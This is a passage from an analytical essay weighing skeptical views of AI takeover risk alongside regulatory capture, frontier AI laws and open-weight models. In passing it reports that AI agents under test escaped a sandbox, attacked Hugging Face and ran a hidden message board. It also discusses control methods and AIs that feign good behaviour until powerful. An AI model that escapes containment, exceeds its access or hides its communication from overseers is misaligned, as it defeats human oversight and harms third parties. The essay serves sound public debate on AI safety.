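where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A decent club player might be 1,200 points below a strong program, which gives about one point in a thousand games. He can be sure of this without being able to predict the program's moves. If he could predict them, he would play as well as it does.

The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who is reassured merely because they can't imagine how the machines would win. But a chess game starts with equal armies, and people currently own the power stations, factories and weapons. A beginner could beat the best chess program if the program had only a king and two pawns. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't have to describe how a superintelligence would win, but they do have to argue that it could get enough resources to do so. Marcus's point about war is strongest here, because armies depend on supplies and on people who follow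 orders. It is weaker if an AI could gain those things by persuasion or theft, or because people handed them over.

Marcus's case against extinction also leaves out the loss of control that many people fear. His main reason for optimism is that people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet, so hardly anything could kill them all. This is a strong reason to expect survivors, but survivors might control very little. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who drive away visitors, would probably live through most disasters, but they have no say in how the rest of the world is run. Millions of indigenous people survived the European conquest of the Americas but lost most of two continents.

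A low estimate for extinction is therefore compatible with a much higher one for takeover. If a takeover had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, a 3% chance of extinction from takeover would mean a 15% chance of takeover. Marcus does not seem to have published a separate figure for losing control.

Marcus has long treated catastrophe and extinction as different questions. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the later one-sentence statement on extinction risk, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He could imagine someone using AI to wreck the markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the conflict ending in nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. In October 2026 he again warned that AI would cost lives and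 that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

### Jordan calls superintelligence science fiction

Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works at the French research institute Inria, objects to an earlier step in the argument. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) is an interview with the French newspaper *Libération* about Coxon and the summer's events. When the interviewer suggested that he found the concept of superintelligence absurd, he corrected this to "a science-fiction term". He thinks society can usefully discuss far-fetched ideas occasionally, but that they do real harm when they dominate the debate. In 2019 he had already warned that the term "artificial intelligence" would cause hysteria.

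Jordan argues against one version of the fear, which he attributes to Hinton. In Jordan's summary, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. We could then make as many copies as we liked and combine what they learned, and the result would grow exponentially into a superintelligence. Jordan says none of these steps is credible.

That goes too far, because companies already run huge numbers of copies of the same model, and developers routinely train a model by giving different data to many copies and merging what they learn. The first step is doubtful, but the later steps don't depend on it, since a system that learns differently from a brain can be copied just as easily. Jordan is more convincing about the exponential growth, for the reasons given in the discussion of Chollet.

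Jordan blames the Hugging Face break-in mainly on bad engineering. He says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. In fact they do set off explosions on purpose, for instance by igniting dust in a strong steel sphere to measure the pressure, but they make sure the sphere will hold. His comparison therefore supports LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes more than it supports the idea that OpenAI had no reason to run the test.

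*Libération* describes Jordan's approach as treating AI as an economic and social phenomenon. On this view, researchers should study a whole system of people, companies and machines rather than the intelligence of one machine. A navigation app, for example, can send thousands of drivers down the same small street. Each driver gets sensible advice, but the street still jams. A cleverer app might not help unless it also took account of what the other drivers were doing. In the interview, Jordan accordingly asks practical questions about what the AI companies' product is and whether customers will switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

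Viewing AI as an economic process is a good way to think about most of what it does now, but it doesn't rule out a takeover. If AI displaced people as motor vehicles displaced horses, through competition among firms that meant no harm, that would be an economic process too.

### If human-level AI comes soon

Jordan thinks the people who predict superintelligence are describing fiction, and a nearer date doesn't change his mind. He therefore doesn't need to say what would happen if human-level AI arrived in 2030. If he is wrong, he has little else to support his position. Superintelligence may be distant or difficult, but calling it science fiction doesn't show that it is impossible. He gives neither a date nor a probability, so new evidence about the pace of AI can hardly count against him.

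Marcus's position is more open to challenge. He grants that superintelligence will presumably come, and his denial that machines will want to take over covers only the present and near future. This argument relies on the danger being far off, so anyone who accepts it still has to ask what happens later. Some of his reasons for a low estimate in 2025 also depended on time. He thought there was almost no chance that Musk would have a billion robots within the decade, and he said people still had time to prepare.

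Of Marcus's reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, human diversity holds up best if human-level AI arrives sooner, but it protects against extinction much better than against takeover. He told Booch that better AI, with values built in directly, might make people safer than they are now. He also doubts that training data alone can align a system that cannot represent and reason about moral principles. If LLMs reached human level in a few years, which he doesn't expect, then by his own account the world would have the wrong kind of AI and no good way to align it. His estimate for that case should be much higher than 3%.

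Marcus can reply that he considers the case very unlikely, but it should still affect his estimate of the risk. Carlsmith points out that someone who can foresee becoming more worried as AI improves should already be more worried now. For example, someone might give human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and expect to put the risk at 10% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. That person's estimate today should be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Marcus has not published the figures needed to calculate his own estimate this way.

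## Kapoor and Narayanan on fast progress and slow effects

Rapid progress is less of a problem for Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan than for Marcus, because their argument does not depend on LLMs failing. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They argue that the effects on society will still take decades, and that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI is minor.

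They give no date for human-level AI. They expect AGI, in the sense of a system that can do all economically valuable work, to keep receding, because people will move into new kinds of work as machines take over the old ones. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

### Why adoption takes longer than invention

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish AI methods, such as LLMs, from the applications that companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications by people and organizations. Methods can improve suddenly, but developing and adopting applications have their own delays. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a long causal chain from capability to impact, in which benefits and risks appear only once someone deploys the AI.

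Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos were widespread but did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Building a useful application can also take a long time. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving brings in better data, but their development took more than two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads.

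The economic data for 2026 mostly fit this account. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. AI use has spread since then, yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that annual growth in output per hour was only 2.1%, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

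These figures cannot rule out faster change later. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. An economy at the start of the extreme path might still look fairly ordinary. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, also accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI normal.

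### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better tools and more knowledge. Likewise, a very capable AI has only the power people give it or it manages to take. Kelly makes a similar point when he says that clever people overrate intelligence.

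A company that uses an AI to pay its bills could give it access to only one account, keep just enough money there for a few days' bills, and have a person approve every new recipient. However clever the AI was, it would have to get around these limits before it could empty the company's other accounts.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, people who fear superintelligence assume that nobody can keep a capable enough AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Kapoor and Narayanan think limiting its power is more promising. They mainly dispute the last two of the five steps in the takeover argument, that AI systems could win power over people and that people would fail to stop them.

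The distinction between capability and power is useful, but the two are not independent, because getting around limits is itself a capability. In the company example, an AI good enough at hacking or persuasion might gain access to the other accounts. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox in July 2026 even though OpenAI had tested it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. They admit that chess is an exception, since a person with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. They think few real tasks are like this. If many turn out to be, people who use AI will often be approving decisions they could not improve or even check.

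AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *Abnormal Technology* answers their doubts about superintelligence much as Felten answered Kelly. It compares those doubts to a joke paper arguing that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size, like intelligence, has many dimensions.

### A forecasting test

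Kapoor and Narayanan made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at both tasks because so much of what happens is random.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what such a limit looks like. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

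p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% gets 0.22. No forecaster can expect to score below 0.21 on this question, so the second forecaster could improve by only 0.01.

However, the first term depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose closer study would split events with a 70% chance into two groups, where two thirds have a 95% chance and the rest have a 20% chance. The average is still 70%, but the best possible score falls to about 0.085. An AI that reads far more than any person might find distinctions like this, so a score close to the limit for human forecasters may not be close to the limit for machines.

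In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

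The forecasting prediction has technically held, since a trained team still matched the best bots. But the two would also tie for a short time if the bots were overtaking the team. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the limit, the two teams should stay close for years, so a clear lead for the bots in 2027 would mean the prediction was probably wrong. Even at equal accuracy, machines would have a practical advantage, because a company could run a bot on thousands of questions a day.

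The persuasion prediction is harder to test. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that existing experiments ask people for very little, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, and it would be unethical to try to talk people into serious harm. A limit on AI persuasion would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI could still gain a good deal of power by persuading people to do things that seem to be in their interest, such as giving it more of their work.

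### Control by ordinary means

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe two extreme ways to control AI. Developers can rely entirely on alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it is running. Or they can have a person approve every action, but then the person tends to approve actions without really checking them, or the developer loses to a less careful competitor.

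Kapoor and Narayanan prefer the many methods in between, most of which come from other fields. The principle of least privilege, from cybersecurity, gives a program access only to what its task requires, as with the bill-paying AI above. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a set limit, and monitors alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Developers can also use simple, reliable AI systems to watch more capable ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this kind of work to take up a growing part of most people's jobs.

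They add that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might run red lights or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the worry that machines will take orders too literally, but a weaker answer to the fear that an AI will pretend to be well-behaved until it has enough power to stop.

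Kapoor and Narayanan call such deception an engineering problem, and say that developers can catch it by inspecting a system's internals and by using other AI systems. When the investigators at OpenAI used the second method, they had to rely on a model they could not fully trust.

For harms that get past these controls, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and keep working. Against phishing emails, for instance, they would rely on spam filters, secure browsers and staff training, because a model prompted to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. The same defenses would work against an AI that sent phishing emails in pursuit of its own goals.

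### What the July break-in changed

In their September 2026 essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan list their mistakes. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing or testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

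The second mistake matters most for their argument. They had said the risks come at the end of the chain, after adoption. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not have to adopt them to be harmed.

Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded something similar in May, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, about human attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who by their account accepts their view of the labor market but not of the dangers. Thompson observes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect few sudden job losses, but it does little to restrain an AI that can act over the internet.

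Kapoor and Narayanan still think their main claims have held up. They say known control methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, though future agents will need better ones. They would put additional money into control rather than alignment, and make companies liable for what their agents do. They also see evidence for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm.

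That is somewhat reassuring, but people only discuss the misbehavior they have found. OpenAI took about two months to understand the first sign of its agents' message board, and a delay like that could do much more harm with more capable agents.

### The revised position

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object both to people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and to people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

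Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people say superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the second group, but want to ask next how to make trials faster. The table compares this text with the original essay.

| Subject | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance | Could be as transformative as electricity | Transformative |
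| Pace of capabilities | Sudden gains possible, but research may face several speed limits | Likely to keep improving quickly |
| AI that automates AI research | Probably a gradual change, with no direct bearing on AI's impacts | A serious possibility that needs regular testing |
| Institutions | Existing controls give several layers of protection | A source of stability, but in need of serious reform |
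| Main limit on AI's effects | How fast people and organizations change | The same |
| Main defense | Resilience, with a small role for alignment | Resilience, with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio |

Their use of the word "transformative" is therefore consistent with their earlier view. Their position on AI that improves AI has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that faster progress in methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". By July 2026, Narayanan was writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Their reassurance now depends on whether a few laboratories produce such a discontinuity.

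Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the usual view into predictions that self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation are imminent, and notes that each combines a direction with a speed. Kapoor and colleagues now take the direction of self-improvement seriously, but they still do not expect superintelligence or accept that transformation is imminent.

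They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In a first experiment, agents built on leading models tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. METR's staff had a similar experience when they asked models to design new evaluations. But Narayanan has said that these weaknesses in creativity and judgment might disappear in the near future, so the argument can't depend on them for long.

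### Competition and the fastest adopters

Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to hospitals, where new software spreads slowly and a tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. AI Futures replies that average adoption is the wrong thing to measure, because the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding that they should.

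In the scenario that worries AI Futures, the important adopters are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies can use their newest models immediately, and they face little regulation. If competition pushed them to let AI run their research, superintelligence could arrive before schools or hospitals had finished adapting to chatbots. AI Futures thinks superintelligence could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

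The evidence on how much authority firms have given their agents is patchy, but it gives AI Futures more support than the productivity figures do. Software companies have handed over authority quickly. One engineer, for example, supervised Claude's rewrite of Bun. That is fairly easy to reconcile with the normal technology view, because programmers can test code and undo changes. OpenAI's decision to relax its safeguards for the ExploitGym test is harder to reconcile, because Kapoor and Narayanan had expected risk to restrain companies and a leading company took the risk anyway.

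In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan answered the worry about competition with examples from other industries. Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies, became the most successful, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was about to close. Where the market fails, they said, regulation can hold companies responsible for their own carelessness, as it eventually did with steamboats. But Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838 and didn't pass an effective one until 1852, by which time boiler explosions had killed more than 2,000 people. The country could survive those explosions while it learned to prevent them, but it might not have the same chance after an AI takeover.

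Narayanan gave a newer answer in September 2026, in response to a chart of how much work Anthropic delegates to AI. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify clearly, while people do the hard-to-define work between those tasks. Those people limit the speed of the whole process, and he thinks this is good because it gives them enough opportunities to oversee the work. He says many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

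However, companies in a race will look for ways to do without people who slow the process down. Narayanan recognizes this danger. He says the balance could break if self-improvement became fully closed-loop, with no people in the process, and that this would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. In 2025 he and Kapoor had wanted regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, but a company that feared losing might decide too early that it is safe.

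They say less about the military, which their original essay explicitly left out because so much information about it is secret. In September they named military AI as one of the specific risks that need investment in defenses. A general who fears that the other side's machines will react faster has a strong reason to remove people from decisions, and customers and safety regulators can do little about it.

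### A risk without a number

Kapoor and Narayanan give no probability of a takeover and argue that such estimates have no foundation, since there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to base them on. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to the risk from asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

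But a risk can be speculative without being small. Before those measurements, 2% was the right figure for anyone deciding whether to prepare. As with Kelly's premises, some chance that the danger is real is enough to keep the estimate well above zero. Kapoor and Narayanan would reject any specific probability of takeover as a guess, but that objection doesn't justify using zero instead.

Their original essay also covers only a limited period. It describes a world with much more advanced AI than existed in 2025, but they do not claim that progress will stop there. "What comes after it? We do not know," they write, adding that people will be better able to prepare once that world arrives. This is reasonable if the next stage is decades away, but less so if capabilities keep improving as quickly as they now expect.

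## Misuse, monopoly and regulatory capture as the risks stressed instead

LeCun, Marcus and Kelly worry more about how people will use AI than about AI acting on its own. All three fear that a few companies will control it, but they disagree about how to prevent that.

Chollet has worried more about manipulation. In *What worries me about AI*, an essay from March 2018, he dismissed the singularity and warned that companies and governments could use AI to steer people's behavior on a huge scale. A social network tracks how its users react and also controls what they see next, so its algorithms can try things out on a person, measure the effect and adjust, much as a game-playing program learns from its score. Chollet wanted users to set the goals of these algorithms themselves. Such manipulation doesn't require human-level AI, so his new date for human-level AI makes little difference to this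 worry. His opinion of the recent laws on AI is less clear.

### Control by a few companies

On 29 October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to shut out competitors. He thought Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. If regulation ended open-source AI, he warned, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet", according to DailyAI. Companies that own the assistants people rely on for news and answers could influence what billions of people believe. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that this prospect keeps him up at night, and that he accepts regulation of products but not of research.

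LeCun's employer, Meta, had an interest in this too. It was giving away its Llama models, and The Decoder suggested that it might want them to become a standard platform, like Google's Android, so that it could sell services on top. The article also said that LeCun could work almost anywhere, so he was probably saying what he believed. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) describes companies on both sides of the dispute lobbying for rules that suited them.

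Marcus blames the people who warn of extinction for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. In his reply to Coxon's interview, he writes that this has been the main effect of a decade of such warnings, because investors put in billions more each time. He considers this concentration of power highly dangerous in itself.

His claim fits the early years best. Worry about AI helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how his concerns led to Anthropic's founding. But Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August 2026, and that revenue would attract investors even without any talk of extinction.

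Kelly expects falling costs to solve the problem. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, on The Technium, he writes that the computing power needed for a given ability halves about every 8 months. Chips are also getting cheaper. If their price per calculation halves every two years, the two trends together halve the cost every six months (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6). Kelly puts the figure at six or seven months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $3,000 in ten years. He concludes that people will be able to own an AI like today's best and train it as they like, without asking a company's permission.

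But AI companies benefit from the same trends and can spend far more. In 2036 a person might own something like the best AI of 2026, while the companies would have something much better. Kelly accepts this and replies that a local AI will be good enough for 99% of what people need. That may be true of bookkeeping, but an AI that does it well might be useless against a much more capable hacker. Cheap AI will give more people access, but not necessarily power comparable to the companies'.

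### California's SB 1047

LeCun's fear about open research became a practical concern in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Fortune (2024), developers would have had to write safety protocols, be able to shut down a runaway model, report security incidents and protect whistleblowers. They would also have been liable for a catastrophe if they had not taken appropriate precautions.

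Liability might lead a company's lawyers to advise against publishing a model's weights, because the company can't see what strangers do with their copies or switch them off. In an *Open Letter*, 228 signatories, many of them academics, said the bill would stifle open-source AI. Bengio disagreed in an article for Fortune (2024), calling the bill targeted and measured. He said he had always supported open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances.

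In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign the bill, and Hinton endorsed their letter. VentureBeat reports that LeCun responded the next day. He said many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do, because they underestimated how hard the next steps would be and overestimated how quickly their employers could take them. This argument assumes that major advances are far off, and it held up poorly, because o3 appeared about three months later and LeCun shortened his own estimate before the end of the year. His objection about open research does not depend on how soon those advances arrive.

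In 2023 LeCun accused the leaders of OpenAI and Google of seeking regulatory capture, but both companies objected to SB 1047. Fortune (2024) lists much of Big Tech among the bill's critics, alongside venture capitalists, startups and open-source groups. Anthropic opposed the first version and said only after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. LeCun could reply that companies want rules only if they can write them, but that would make his accusation very hard to test, because both supporting and opposing a rule would count as signs of capture.

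Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. A year later California passed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that both laws apply only to model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power.

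### The capture argument, step by step

The argument that safety rules serve the leading companies goes roughly like this:

1. A leading company warns that AI could be catastrophic.
2. Alarmed officials impose rules on developers.
3. Following the rules costs a small developer about as much as a large one.
4. Small developers and open-weight projects give up, and the leading companies face less competition.

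David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of this strategy. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes Sacks's view that Anthropic uses fear to get regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with.

People often treat AI executives' self-interest as a reason to disbelieve their warnings. LeCun told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that people should not listen to the heads of AI companies because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". That is sensible advice, but if an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence for or against the danger.

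Anyone judging the danger then has to look for evidence from people with less to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In May of that year, Marcus told a US Senate committee that AI should pass a safety review before wide release, as drugs do. Altman, testifying beside him, proposed an agency to license the most capable models. If Altman wanted to keep out competitors, that would be a reason to examine his plan's details, but Marcus had no such motive and asked for something similar.

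A company can be right about the danger of AI and still propose rules that happen to favor it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes better use of the point about interests. He wants regulation and is willing to grant that Amodei is sincere, but he observes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow down, and he doesn't think the leader should decide the pace. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise criticizes Trump for opposing regulation and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

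The third step depends on which companies the rules cover. Suppose audits, security and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That would be a negligible expense for Anthropic. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it, and a startup with $10 million could not afford to comply. If the rules apply to all three, Sacks is right that they favor the biggest. If they exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing and gains a small advantage over its larger rivals.

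Companies can also capture a regulator by making it too lenient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulating AI. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The remedy for this kind of capture is a stricter and more independent regulator, nearly the opposite of what Sacks wants.

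### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. An agency could stop a company from training a model if the model's abilities had passed some threshold and its safeguards had not kept up. Parekh calls this close to a license to train.

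Amodei also wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture. He said that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Whether he is right depends largely on the thresholds. Most refer to FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

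| Law or proposal | Status | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Model costs at least $100 million to train |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposed in June 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

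Companies in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called its limit of 10²⁶ FLOP an acceptable starting point.

Sacks objects to Anthropic's lower figure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he says leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much. But under Anthropic's (2026) framework, a company has to meet both conditions, so a startup that trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model but earned only $30 million a year would be exempt. Amodei's November outline may not keep these exact limits, but if it does, Sacks's complaint about small developers is mostly wrong.

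The charge of regulatory capture has some basis, because startups can grow large enough for the rules to cover them. An Anthropic lobbyist told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the revenue threshold in the state bills Anthropic supports, but WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones might do so soon. Those startups would be the most serious new competitors to Anthropic and OpenAI. They could afford the $20 million cost, but delays in getting a model approved might hurt them more.

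Sacks and Amodei disagree less than their language suggests. In an October post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks conceded that some ideas in a draft bill could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". Amodei says he tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. To settle which companies the rules should cover, they mainly need to agree on a numerical threshold.

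The number is hard to choose because exempting small developers also exempts any dangerous models they build. Using Kelly's figure of 8 months, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years, which is Anthropic's lower limit. A small company could then train it without meeting the revenue condition. Anthropic recognizes part of this problem in its framework and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. That would cover dangerous small models but bring back the costs for small developers that Sacks complains about.

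Amodei's position on state laws is also mixed evidence of regulatory capture. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill that would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A company that wanted only to protect itself would usually prefer one lenient national law, so his position counts somewhat against the charge of capture. But fifty sets of rules would be easier for a large company to follow than for a small one.

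According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability costs a careful small company little until something goes wrong, but it works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, even if it causes a thousand times that much damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

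### Open models and cyberattacks

In September the engineer Jake Gold (2026) published *An open letter to Dario*, asking Amodei to call for a law that any model a company offers to the public must be open-weight. Gold proposed this as a remedy for monopoly, but it would also slow the race, because a company would have less reason to spend billions on a model that its competitors could copy the day it was released.

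Sacks also defends open models. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) recounts his argument that American companies can download a Chinese model, train it further and run it on their own computers without sending data to China. He said Cursor and Thinking Machines had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Open weights help newcomers like these compete because they don't have to train a large model from scratch.

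The usual objection is that criminals can download the same models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

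Both sides of the debate over open models can use this report. Some attackers bought illicit access instead of downloading model weights, so keeping weights secret would not have stopped them all. And if ordinary precautions work, banning open models may be a poor way to reduce cybercrime.

Even if AI only makes attacks cheaper, that is still worrying. Suppose one attack in a hundred succeeds and brings in $50,000, so each attempt earns $500 on average. If an attempt costs $1,000, nobody will bother. If AI reduces the cost to $250, criminals can profit by attacking every organization they can find, including small ones that weren't worth attacking before. Those organizations are often the slowest to adopt good security practices.

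Defenders have advantages too. They can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. With an open model, they can do this without sending the code to an outside company, and the model will keep working if a supplier withdraws its service. Which side gains more depends on how quickly defenders find and fix flaws compared with how quickly attackers exploit them.

Open models lag behind closed ones, which helps here. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI estimated the gap in October. Companies with the best closed models can use those months to let defenders find flaws first. Gold's law would remove this head start, because attackers and defenders would receive each new model on the same day. A company can also cut off a user it catches misusing its closed model, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can train away an open model's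 refusals.

The case for openness is weaker in biology. Amodei argues that attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders and that a catastrophe could be much worse. A company can install a software patch in an hour, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes many months at best. An open model that helped amateurs make a dangerous virus could therefore do great harm even if it also helped vaccine researchers.

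If Kelly is right about costs, restricting the release of weights can only delay misuse. A model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $10 million in three or four years, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to improve defenses against the attacks that such models make easier. The Decoder noted in 2023 that critics of Meta's openness were already worried about cyberwarfare and bioterrorism. The models of that time were too weak to settle the argument, and their harmlessness is little evidence that it is safe to release a model that can do a skilled hacker's work.

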